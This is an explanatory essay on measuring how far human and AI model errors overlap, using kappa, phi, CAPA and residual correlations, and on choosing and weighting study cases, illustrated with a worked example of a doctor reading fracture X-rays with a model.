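*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives an interpretation that connects these measures. Suppose one party copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of cases and answers independently on the rest. If both are equally accurate, kappa equals the fraction copied. The accuracies in the X-ray example differ, so kappa has to be adjusted. The four-cell table is what we would expect if the doctor copied the model's result on 47% of X-rays and was right on 76% of the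 others. That 47% is also the gap between the doctor's accuracy when the model is right (87%) and when it is wrong (40%). The doctor hasn't seen the model's answers, so the copying is only a way to picture the size of the correlation.

All these measures are noisier than accuracy. Klein and colleagues estimate the noise by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the cases with replacement and recalculating kappa. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and it was widest when accuracy was very high or very low. Small samples also tend to give values that are too low. If either the human or the model happens to make no errors in the sample, kappa is zero regardless of the other's errors.

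For the X-ray example, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.34 to 0.49. With 200 X-rays in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.25 to 0.58. The doctor's accuracy when the model is wrong would then be estimated from 30 cases, with an interval of roughly 22% to 58%. A study large enough to measure overall accuracy well may therefore be too small to measure overlap.

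### Correlation from difficulty alone

A positive correlation can arise because some X-rays are harder for everyone, so it does not by itself show that the doctor and the model read X-rays in a similar way. Suppose that, of 1,000 X-rays, 500 are easy and 500 are hard. A doctor and a model each misread 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group.

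| | 500 easy | 500 hard | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| Model wrong | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| Both wrong (expected) | 1.25 | 61.25 | 62.5 |

Each is 80% accurate overall, so unrelated errors would overlap on 40 X-rays. The expected overlap is 62.5, and phi is about 0.14, although phi is zero among the easy X-rays and zero among the hard ones. In general, if the human errs on case $i$ with probability $h_i$ and the model with probability $m_i$, and nothing else links their errors, then

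$$e_{HM} = e_H e_M + \mathrm{Cov}(h_i, m_i)$$

The covariance is positive whenever cases that are hard for the human tend to be hard for the model too. The earlier formula for two doctors is the special case where $h_i = m_i$.

Difficulty could even account for the whole phi of 0.42 in the main example. If all the errors fell on a third of the X-rays, and the doctor misread 60% of that third and the model independently misread 45% of it, the expected results would match the original four-cell table exactly. So the table alone isn't enough to tell whether the doctor and the model share a method or just struggle with the same images. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy.

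To test whether difficulty explains the correlation, one can group the cases by something that doesn't depend on the doctor's or the model's answers, such as how far the bone is displaced or how often other doctors misread the image, and calculate phi within each group. Estimating how many errors the model could help correct doesn't require removing the effect of difficulty, because the doctor and the model share the same 90 errors whatever the cause. But a phi that comes from difficulty depends on the mix of cases. A hospital that sent only the hard half of the X-rays in the table to the doctor and the model would find no correlation between their errors.

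### Many possible answers

If the task also includes naming the type of fracture, the doctor and the model can give different wrong answers. *Error consistency* does not measure this difference, a limitation that *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) pointed out soon after the measure appeared.

A doctor will probably feel more confident in a wrong answer if the model repeats it, but may take another look if the model gives a different wrong answer. Hemmer and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour while the AI reports no cancer. Comparing the reasons for the two answers might lead to the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour, which neither had proposed.

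One direct measure of error overlap is how often two parties give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this measure for pairs of language models. On one set of four-option questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would do so a third of the time.

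Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a single measure, CAPA, which has the same form as kappa but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Suppose each X-ray has five possible answers and the original totals stay the same, with 90 cases in which both are wrong. If the doctor and the model give the same wrong answer in 60 of those cases, they agree on 740 + 60 = 800 X-rays. The agreement expected by chance is 0.68 for correct answers plus 0.03 × ¼ for matching wrong ones, or 0.6875 in all. CAPA is therefore

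$$\frac{0.80 - 0.6875}{1 - 0.6875} = 0.36$$

CAPA would be 0.46 if all 90 wrong answers matched and 0.24 if they matched only as often as random choice among the wrong options would produce. Kappa would be 0.41 in both cases. CAPA can also use the probability that a model assigns to each option, which distinguishes a nearly undecided model from an almost certain one even if both give the same answer. People usually give a single answer, which CAPA treats as having a probability of 1. CAPA assumes that chance errors spread evenly over the wrong options, so one especially tempting wrong diagnosis is enough to raise it.

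### Numerical estimates

When people and models estimate a number, such as a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, they are almost never exactly right, so a four-cell table of right and wrong answers is of little use. The natural replacement is the correlation between their *residuals*, each estimate minus the true value. A positive correlation means the model tends to overestimate in the same cases as the doctor. The same calculation applies to forecasts once the outcomes are known.

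This correlation is unaffected by any error that is constant across cases. If the doctor and the model both overestimate age by ten months on average, and their variations around that average are unrelated, the correlation is zero. A study should therefore report the average residual of each alongside the correlation.

Errors in the supposedly true values can also make two estimators' errors look more alike than they are. If a recorded age is a year too low, both estimates will look a year too high. If the errors in the records vary as much as each estimator's own errors, two estimators with unrelated errors will have a residual correlation of 0.5. The same problem may affect another result from Kim and colleagues, who had 20 language models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the pairs. Two models of average accuracy from different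 companies had a residual correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation could come from errors in the researchers' ratings, since, as they acknowledge, such judgements are subjective.

### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues trace differences between human and model errors to two sources. One is *information asymmetry*, where the person and the model have different facts about the case, as when a driving system uses laser sensors whose readings the driver can't see. The other is *capability asymmetry*, where they have the same facts but process them differently.

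A simulation by Rastogi and colleagues illustrates how shared information affects the overlap between human and model errors. A simulated human and a simulated model each try to predict an outcome determined by ten equally important features plus random noise. Each has access to some features that the other lacks. The residual correlation is about 0.17 when they share no features and 0.5 when they share eight of the ten. It stays above zero even with no shared features because neither can predict the noise. The best joint estimate tended to blend both predictions when they had little information in common, and to rely on one or the other when they had a lot.

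Rastogi and colleagues also classify the differences in more detail, by task definition, input, internal processing and output. The task definition can differ because people may pursue goals that the model was not built for. A banker may approve a doubtful loan to keep a valued client, which will count as an error if the test measures only repayment. The input includes past experience as well as facts about the case. People draw on a lifetime of experience in many fields, whereas a model learns from many examples of one task, each with a fixed set of details. If those examples are people's decisions, the model may also learn their mistakes, which would increase the overlap.

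According to the taxonomy's internal processing category, people are worse than models at perceiving small numerical differences, but they have beliefs about what causes what. These beliefs can help with a case unlike any in the model's training data, though they also lead people to see causes where there are only coincidences. People and models also differ in consistency, which the taxonomy places under output. The same person may judge the same case differently on another day, while a standard model will repeat its answer. This inconsistency reduces the correlation between human and model errors because it is unrelated to the model's mistakes, but it doesn't mean that the person knows anything the model doesn't. A low correlation is therefore most useful when human accuracy is high.

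People don't always know which of their information the model lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, cite interviews with workers on child-maltreatment hotlines who were unsure what the AI model took into account. The researchers asked 664 people to predict house prices with a model's help, and reminded some of them which features the model lacked. The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's estimate with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate. Among people with little experience of house prices, giving the reminders only during training made predictions worse.

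### Two experiments that changed the overlap

Hemmer and colleagues tested each source of difference in an experiment. To vary information, they had a model estimate the listing prices of 15 houses from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants received the same details, and about half also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never had. Each person estimated the price alone, then saw the model's estimate and gave a final answer. The analysis covered 101 people.

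| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With the photograph, people aided by the model significantly outperformed the model alone, but without it their small advantage could easily have been chance. Hemmer and colleagues also calculated how much the model's average error would fall if someone who knew the true prices picked the better of the two initial estimates for every house. The reduction was $42,995 without the photograph and $61,970 with it. Participants achieved 34% of that reduction without the photograph and 45% with it, although they lost part of the benefit by making other estimates worse.

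People working on their own were 20% more accurate with the photograph, so the larger gain doesn't isolate the effect of making different errors. The significance tests treat the participants as the sample and the houses as fixed, so they don't show that the result would hold for another 15 houses.

The other experiment kept the model's accuracy constant and varied which images it got wrong. Participants sorted 15 distorted images into 16 categories, such as dog or aeroplane. Hemmer and colleagues trained one image-recognition model in the usual way and a "complementary" model that also learned from people's answers, to improve it on images that people found hard. They then chose the images so that each model was wrong on exactly four of the 15 and the two were never wrong on the same image. The 144 participants each worked with one of the models, again answering alone before seeing its suggestion.

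The published error rates are enough to work out the overlap, pooling all participants:

| | Ordinary model | Complementary model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, model alone | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Errors, people alone | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Shared errors | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Error correlation (phi) | 0.61 | −0.30 |
| Human accuracy when the model is wrong | 24% | 93% |
| Errors, people with the model | 24.7% | 14.6% |

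People using the complementary model made about 40% fewer errors than people using the ordinary one, although the first two rows give no reason to expect much difference between the models. When people using the complementary model had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the correct answer 89% of the time, compared with 58% for those with the ordinary model. This may be because the complementary model failed on images that people found easy, where they had good reason to be confident. However, they also rejected more of the model's correct suggestions.

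The images were hand-picked, so the experiment shows what a difference between human and model errors can do, but not how often such a difference occurs. On the full test set, the complementary model was wrong 33.75% of the time, against 26.66% for the ordinary model. A developer who trains a model to complement people may have to accept more errors from the model, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how well people catch them.

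### Are the errors becoming more alike?

Geirhos and colleagues introduced *error consistency* to test whether image-recognition networks see as people do. In one test on 1,280 pictures that gave an object the texture of a different object, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. A network designed to imitate the brain's visual system also had a kappa of 0.07 with people, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The two networks therefore failed on largely the same pictures, while people tended to fail on different ones.

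*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) qualifies this finding. It concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency between people and networks. In another of the original tests, which used silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%. Kappa between two parties with those accuracies can't exceed 0.56, while two equally accurate people could reach 1. The 2025 paper also used recordings of brain activity from monkeys, and found that different networks were about as consistent with each other (average kappa 0.23) as the monkeys were (0.22), and less consistent with the monkeys (0.13).

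Klein and colleagues recalculated results for 52 image models with confidence intervals. The gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise. A hospital therefore often could not use such scores to decide which of two models makes errors less like those of its doctors.

The 2025 evidence on language models mostly concerns how similar they are to one another. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and found that CAPA rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On the four-option questions, their regression predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies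 both err, they will give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The prediction rises to 74% for two models one standard deviation above average accuracy.

Some of this convergence may be an artefact of mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, good models will give the same correct answer and the test will record a shared error. Such questions make up a larger share of models' apparent errors as the models improve. Both studies also used models available by early 2025, which newer models have since outperformed.

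If the trend is real, a hospital that buys a second model to check the first will get less protection than it might expect. The trend doesn't show that models' errors are becoming more like doctors' errors, because models that learn from similar data could grow more alike while still failing on X-rays that a doctor finds easy. A better model may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them with the doctor, as in the example where the model misreads only 20 X-rays. An overlap measured with last year's model is therefore a poor guide to this year's, and the hospital would need to run the new model on the same X-rays and fill in the table again. It can reuse the doctor's unaided answers.

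## Choosing study cases whose errors match those of real use

A four-cell table describes only the cases used to build it. The hospital in the X-ray example wants to know how its doctor and model would do on next year's patients, so the study needs X-rays on which they make errors like those they would make at work. Four things have to match real use: how often the model errs, what kinds of error it makes, how often the human errs, and how the two sets of errors overlap case by case.

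Researchers often choose cases for reasons other than how well the errors match those of real use. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 articles on human–AI decision-making and found little stated justification for the choice of task. The reason given in one study was that datasets were plentiful, and in another that earlier studies had used the same task.

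### Equal error rates, different overlap

Suppose a study gets both error rates right, with the doctor misreading 200 of 1,000 X-rays and the model misreading 150. They could still both misread anywhere from 0 to 150 of the same X-rays. Each row below keeps the error rates fixed and changes only this overlap. As before, the doctor keeps the correct answer in 40% of the cases where only the model is wrong, and switches to the model's correct answer in 76% of the cases where only the doctor was wrong at first.

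| Shared errors | Both right | Model-only errors | Human-only errors | Accuracy of assisted doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 150 | 200 | 86.3% |
| 30 (chance) | 680 | 120 | 170 | 85.8% |
| 90 (original example) | 740 | 60 | 110 | 84.8% |
| 150 | 800 | 0 | 50 | 83.8% |

The model is 85% accurate in every row, so the top two rows show complementarity and the bottom two don't. A researcher who checked only that both accuracies were realistic could have reached either conclusion.

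Whether the doctor using the model is more accurate than the model alone depends on the ratio of model-only errors to human-only errors. The doctor corrects 40% of the model-only errors and wrongly overrules the model on 24% of the human-only errors. To be more accurate than the model, this doctor needs at least 59 model-only errors for every 100 human-only errors, but the original table has 55.

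The kind of error can differ even when all four cells of the table match perfectly. A model that misses fractures could produce the same numbers as one that raises false alarms. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested three simulated models that were equally accurate but differed in their balance of misses and false alarms. Volunteers on a citizen-science website watched video clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or stalled, first alone and then with a model's recommendations.

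The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. When the model missed fewer stalls but raised more false alarms, they could reject the false alarms fairly easily, and their accuracy improved. Novices improved without reaching the model's accuracy, and volunteers about as accurate as the model were the most sensitive to how it was tuned. A study should therefore reproduce misses and false alarms separately, and recruit people with the same spread of skill as the eventual users.

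### Weighting an enriched sample

Studying disagreements with representative cases is expensive, because the doctor and the model both read 740 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly. Researchers can save money with an *enriched sample*, which contains a larger share of errors, or of rare or hard cases, than real use does. Benchmarks that include only tasks on which models do poorly are also enriched.

Suppose researchers take 100 X-rays from each cell of the table. On these 400 X-rays, the unaided doctor and the model each have a recorded accuracy of 50%. The assisted doctor correctly reads all 100 X-rays that both had read correctly, 40 of the model-only errors, about 76 of the human-only errors and none of the shared errors. The assisted doctor's accuracy is therefore 54.1%, four points higher than either alone, which looks like complementarity.

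To correct this, the researchers need the share of real cases that falls in each cell, which I'll call $\pi_c$ for cell $c$, and the assisted doctor's accuracy within that cell, $a_c$. They multiply the two for each cell and add up the results:

$$A_{HM} = \sum_c \pi_c\, a_c$$

| Cell | Share of study | Share of real use ($\pi_c$) | Assisted accuracy ($a_c$) | Contribution | Weight per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
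| Both right | 25% | 74% | 100% | 74.0 points | 2.96 |
| Model-only errors | 25% | 6% | 40% | 2.4 points | 0.24 |
| Human-only errors | 25% | 11% | 76.4% | 8.4 points | 0.44 |
| Shared errors | 25% | 9% | 0% | 0 points | 0.36 |

The contributions add up to 84.8%. The same calculation brings the model back to 85% and the unaided doctor back to 80%, so the apparent complementarity disappears. An equivalent method, shown in the last column, is to weight each case by its cell's share of real use divided by that cell's share of the study.

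The weighted estimate is also sensitive to the X-rays that the doctor and the model each read correctly on their own. The example assumes that the doctor never abandons a correct answer on these X-rays. If the doctor did so on just one of the 100, the weighted accuracy would fall by 0.74 points, more than three times the gap between the assisted doctor and the model.

Measures of how well people use advice need the same correction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a baseline, the better of the human alone and the AI alone, calculated for a randomly chosen case from the experiment. That baseline is 50% in the enriched sample but 85% in the hospital.

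Choosing X-rays because a doctor once misread them can also make the advice look more helpful than it is, because some of those errors will have been lapses. If a second unaided reading would correct 20 of the 100 human-only errors, the study could wrongly attribute up to 20 corrections to the advice. When X-rays are chosen because the doctor read them correctly, the doctor may misread some of them the second time even without advice, and the study could wrongly attribute those errors to the advice. A control group that rereads the same X-rays without advice can measure both effects.

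### An experiment that made people and AI equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had a good reason to select cases by accuracy in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the best-known experiment to do so. They wanted to test whether explanations help when people and AI are about equally good and each has something to offer. Earlier studies that reported benefits from AI explanations had mostly used an AI far more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51%, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. In such a study, explanations could help people do better than they would alone (augmentation), but were unlikely to help the pair do better than both the person and the AI alone (complementarity).

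The researchers chose three tasks that crowdworkers could do with little training: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. For each kind of review, they then picked 50 unambiguous examples on which the AI was 84% accurate, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. For the LSAT, they picked 20 questions, and the AI answered 65% of them correctly.

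Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences that supported the AI's answer. Some versions also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low. The LSAT cases were written arguments adapted from a preparation book. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right. People who worked on reviews earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which gave them a reason to do more than copy the AI.

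People with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Seeing an apparent justification for an answer seems to have made people more willing to accept it, whether or not it was correct.

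That result may depend on the explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions, and people shown explanations written by a language model had both the highest rate of agreement with correct predictions and the highest rate of recovery from wrong ones. The paper recommends reporting these two rates separately. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden the effect that Bansal and colleagues found, and the weighting formula also requires separate rates.

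The gain over unaided people was smallest on book reviews, at 2.2% in relative terms, compared with 20.1% on the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to greater overlap between human and AI errors. This is a little hard to follow, because they also report that most people working alone were right on most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. The clearer explanation is that the book reviews included few cases that people found hard and the AI got right, so the AI had few chances to improve people's answers. About 30% of the book-review participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the LSAT.

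The comparison between explanations and confidence scores is fair because every condition used the same cases. The experiment also shows that people and an AI of similar accuracy can achieve complementarity, but it doesn't show that they would achieve it on reviews in general, where the AI's accuracy might be much higher than 84%.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the people who scored 89% on beer reviews were right on 95% of the reviews that the AI classified correctly. They must then have been right on about 58% of those it got wrong. If the AI were 94% accurate in real use and people treated its right and wrong answers as before, the pair would score

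$$0.94 \times 0.95 + 0.06 \times 0.575 = 0.928$$

The pair would now be worse than the AI. With these assumed rates, complementarity disappears once the AI's accuracy reaches 92%.

Confidence scores may also have been unusually informative in this sample. When the researchers split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, seven of its eight errors fell in the less confident half, so participants saw only one confident mistake per set. An AI that makes confident mistakes more often in real use would be harder to correct, and weighting the study's results could not account for this because one example cannot represent all such mistakes.

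### Behaviour that changes with the sample

Weighting assumes that the doctor would handle a given X-ray the same way whatever the other X-rays were like. This is a strong assumption, because the model is wrong on half the X-rays in the enriched sample but only 15% of those at work. A doctor who notices the higher error rate will probably trust the model less than they would at work.

Suppose this doctor becomes wary of the model during the study, keeping the correct answer in 60% of the model-only errors instead of 40%, but accepting the model's correction in only 55% of the human-only errors instead of 76%. The weighted accuracy is then 83.7%. This figure assumes the doctor would be just as wary at work. The doctor would see fewer model errors there and so be less wary, and the actual accuracy would be 84.8%.

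Comments from participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment suggest that people adjust in this way. One person judging book reviews stopped following the AI after getting two answers wrong. Another, judging beer reviews, made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time. Participants received feedback after every case, so they could adjust more quickly than most doctors could.

The pattern of the model's errors matters as well as their number. In an online experiment reported in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They worked with two models, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The second model disrupted people's ability to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. The researchers had suspected that people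 find it harder to tell good advice from bad when much of it names the same disease. The sample is small and the participants were not doctors, but a study that picked dengue cases to make the model's errors more frequent could create this problem through its choice of cases.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced both kinds of error, except for misses when 10% of images contained a target and false alarms when 90% did. In one of the experiments, individuals in those conditions made these errors more than half the time, so adding more people made the pooled answer worse.

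If fractures appear in 10% of the hospital's X-rays but in half of the study's, the doctor will probably miss a smaller share of fractures in the study than at work. The study would then understate how many human-only errors the model could correct. Weighting the cases can correct the share of fractures, but it can't recover the misses the doctor would have made if fractures had been rare.

### Errors on a different task

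When a model does several tasks, people may judge it on one by its mistakes on another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. The 611 participants played farmers and used the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed to predict how much water two invented crops needed. They received a useful hint for one crop, to concentrate on wind and ignore temperature, but had to work out the rule for the other themselves. After studying the AI's record on both crops and completing ten practice rounds, they decided in each of ten paid rounds which predictions to hand over to it.

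Participants violated *choice independence*, which means that the decision to hand over one task doesn't depend on how well the AI does an unrelated one. In one version of the experiment, they handed over 46% of the easy predictions when the AI was as good as possible on both crops, but 35% when it made systematic errors on the hard crop. In another version, with a different pattern of random error, the share fell from 52% to 41%. The AI's predictions for the easy crop were equally good throughout, and handing them over was always the better choice in the long run.

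When the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, participants in one version handed over more of the hard-crop predictions (82%, up from 71%), the opposite of the effect on the easy crop. The other version showed no significant change. Erlei and colleagues had not expected the increase. This makes studies harder to design, because even the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

Participants had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction for that round, whereas a doctor sees the model's answer. The two tasks were also similar, so, as the researchers acknowledge, some participants may have judged the AI on irrigation as a whole. Doctors might likewise judge a model on X-rays as a whole, because reading wrist X-rays is similar to reading chest X-rays. If the hospital's model will read both, a study that shows doctors only wrist X-rays could misjudge how far they will trust it. Including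 some chest X-rays in their usual proportion would be a sensible precaution.

### Cases unlike the training data

Models are usually tested on cases drawn at random from the same collection as their training data. Real use also includes unfamiliar cases, on which models tend to do worse. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) asked whether people contribute more on such cases in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*.

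One study used three prediction tasks: whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five professions an online biography described. The models for the first two tasks were trained only on defendants in their mid-twenties or older, and the model for the third was trained on longer biographies. Younger defendants and short biographies were therefore unlike the training data. Each of the 1,296 participants per task judged ten cases that resembled the training data and ten that did not, with or without the model's help.

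| Task | People alone / AI alone, familiar cases | People alone / AI alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% / 68.4% | 55.9% / 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% / 65.5% | 54.5% / 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% / 84.1% | 68.4% / 76.6% |

On familiar cases, assisted people did worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, and in the two tasks about defendants assisted people were sometimes slightly ahead, but never significantly. People and the AI were almost equally accurate on unfamiliar pretrial cases, a condition Bansal and colleagues had created by selecting cases, but assisted people still did not achieve complementarity. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparable accuracy may not be enough for complementarity.

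In the pretrial task, people also agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. This held even for participants who never saw the predictions, so at least part of the change came from less overlap between human and AI errors rather than better judgement about when to trust the AI. In the profession task, the gap narrowed mainly because people agreed more often with the AI's correct predictions on short biographies. A correction for unfamiliar cases would therefore not carry over from one task to another.

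Half of the cases in this experiment were unfamiliar, and the researchers divided the data so that the AI's accuracy would drop as much as possible. Both choices make sense for studying the effect, but neither predicts real use. In the pretrial task, the AI is 3.3 points ahead of unaided people when the mix is equal. If only 10% of real defendants were unfamiliar, the lead would be 6.7 points. The hospital should find out what share of its patients differ from those in the model's training data, and how they differ, before deciding how many X-rays from such patients to include.

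### Reader studies of medical devices

Developers of medical imaging software routinely face these problems. To show that a product helps, they often run a *reader study*, in which a group of doctors reads the same images with and without the software. The images usually include a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see, because a representative set would have to be very large. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, a study that needs 100 cancers would have to include about 10,000 mammograms.

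Reader studies handle part of the problem by reporting *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases that doctors detect, separately from *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that they clear. Adding more cancers to the sample doesn't arithmetically change either figure, but it does change how likely a positive result is to be correct. Von Felten and colleagues give the standard example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. In a study where half the women had cancer, the figure would be 89%.

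But sensitivity and specificity are still averages over the cases in the sample. If the sample contains unusually subtle cancers, the overlap between the doctors' misses and the software's may differ from the overlap in the clinic, and weighting by disease alone won't correct the difference. The prevalence effect can also change sensitivity and specificity, since doctors who expect half the images to show cancer may look harder and raise more alarms.

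The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology allows developers, as a practical necessity, to enrich a study sample with diseased cases and with cases that doctors are known to find difficult, provided these fall within the product's intended use. The guidance warns that enrichment can affect how doctors perform. It also favours designs in which every doctor reads every case, with an analysis that allows for variation among both doctors and cases.

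A reader study is a reasonable test of whether software can help doctors under study conditions, but a weaker guide to how much it will help in a clinic. Inkpen and colleagues cite work by Lehman and colleagues on screening mammography, in which computer-assisted detection was associated with lower sensitivity and no overall improvement. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by publishing how often each type of case appears in the study and in practice, so that a hospital can apply its own weights.

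### How many cases, and how to draw them

The smallest cell that matters usually decides the size of the study. To estimate a share $\pi$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, one needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\pi(1-\pi)}{d^2}$$

representative cases. Model-only errors make up 6% of the X-rays, so estimating that share to within 2 points takes $3.84 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 / 0.02^2$, or about 540. Those 540 X-rays would contain only 32 or so model-only errors, too few to learn much about what the doctor does with them.

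| Quantity | Margin | Representative X-rays needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model-only errors (6%) | 2 points | 540 |
| Share of model-only errors (6%) | 1 point | 2,170 |
| How often the doctor keeps the right answer when only the model is wrong (40%) | 10 points | 1,540, to obtain 92 such errors |
| How often the doctor accepts the model's correction (76%) | 10 points | 630, to obtain 70 such errors |

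The study can therefore use two samples. Unaided doctors and the model each read a large representative sample to estimate the share of cases in each cell. Doctors read a smaller enriched sample with the model's help to measure how they behave within each cell. The weighting formula then combines the two sets of results.

Suppose the hospital fills in its four-cell table from 1,000 representative X-rays, then gives the doctor 100 from each cell with the model's answer. The estimated difference in accuracy between the assisted doctor and the model would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points. An estimate based only on assisted readings of 400 randomly chosen X-rays would have a margin of 2.2 points. Milder enrichment may be a better compromise. The doctor could read 240 X-rays that both read correctly, 50 model-only errors, 70 human-only errors and 40 shared errors. The margin would then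 be about 1.6 points, and the model would be right on 78% of the X-rays instead of 50%, which gives the doctor less reason to behave differently from usual.

None of these designs could distinguish 84.8% from 85%. That would take about 48,000 representative readings, so it makes more sense to decide beforehand what difference would matter to the hospital and plan the study to detect it. The margins also depend on the doctor never changing an answer that the model agrees with, which a pilot should check.

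A pilot of 100 representative X-rays would contain about six model-only errors, and the 95% interval for their share would run from roughly 3% to 12%. That is precise enough to plan the main study but not to weight its results. The pilot can also show how sensitive people are to the errors they see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) sets out a design that varies the number of AI errors (one, three or five) separately from whether they occur on easy or hard tasks, on the reasoning that a mistake on an easy task is more surprising and could damage trust more. If the pilot finds strong reactions of this kind, the main study should stay close to the real error rate, even though that costs more.

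To draw the main sample, researchers can sort the available cases into strata by features recorded in advance, such as whether there is a fracture, the type of scanner, the patient's age and the model's confidence. They then draw cases at random within each stratum and record each case's probability of selection. Each case's weight is one divided by that probability. Weighting cannot correct for a stratum with no cases in the sample, so rare but important groups need a guaranteed minimum number of cases. Researchers should fix these rules before seeing the assisted results, since choosing cases afterwards would let them favour a particular result.

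Finally, the uncertainty estimate has to account for variation among both people and cases. If ten doctors each read the same 400 X-rays, their 4,000 readings are not independent, because all ten may misread the same misleading X-ray and a careless doctor may misread many X-rays. If the benefit of assistance varies among doctors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average benefit for five doctors has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, however many X-rays they read.

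The bootstrap described earlier for error consistency can handle this if the researchers resample both the doctors and the X-rays within each stratum. Each time, they recalculate the weighted difference between the assisted doctors and the model, using the selected doctors' readings of the selected X-rays. With only three or four doctors, even this interval will be unreliable, and money is usually better spent on recruiting doctors than on adding X-rays.

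## The largest gain that human and model could reach together

In the original X-ray example, the doctor, the model or both are right on 740 + 60 + 110 = 910 of the 1,000 X-rays. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would be 91% accurate, which is the *oracle ceiling*. The other 90 X-rays are shared errors, so choosing between the two answers can't help with them.

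### How the ceiling follows from the table

Let $a$ be the share of cases that both get right, $b$ the share of model-only errors and $c$ the share of human-only errors. The doctor's accuracy is $a + b$, the model's is $a + c$, and the ceiling is $a + b + c$. Its margin over the better of the two is

$$(a + b + c) - \max(a + b,\ a + c) = \min(b, c)$$

The margin is therefore the smaller of the two single-error cells, which here is the 60 model-only errors, or 6 points. The ceiling is 11 points above the doctor alone, but copying the model would already gain 5 of those points.

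To reach 91%, the doctor would have to follow the model in the 110 of the 170 disagreements where it is right and overrule it in the other 60. The doctor usually can't do this because there is no way to know which answer is right when making the decision. The doctor has two conflicting answers and an X-ray that either the doctor or the model has already misread.

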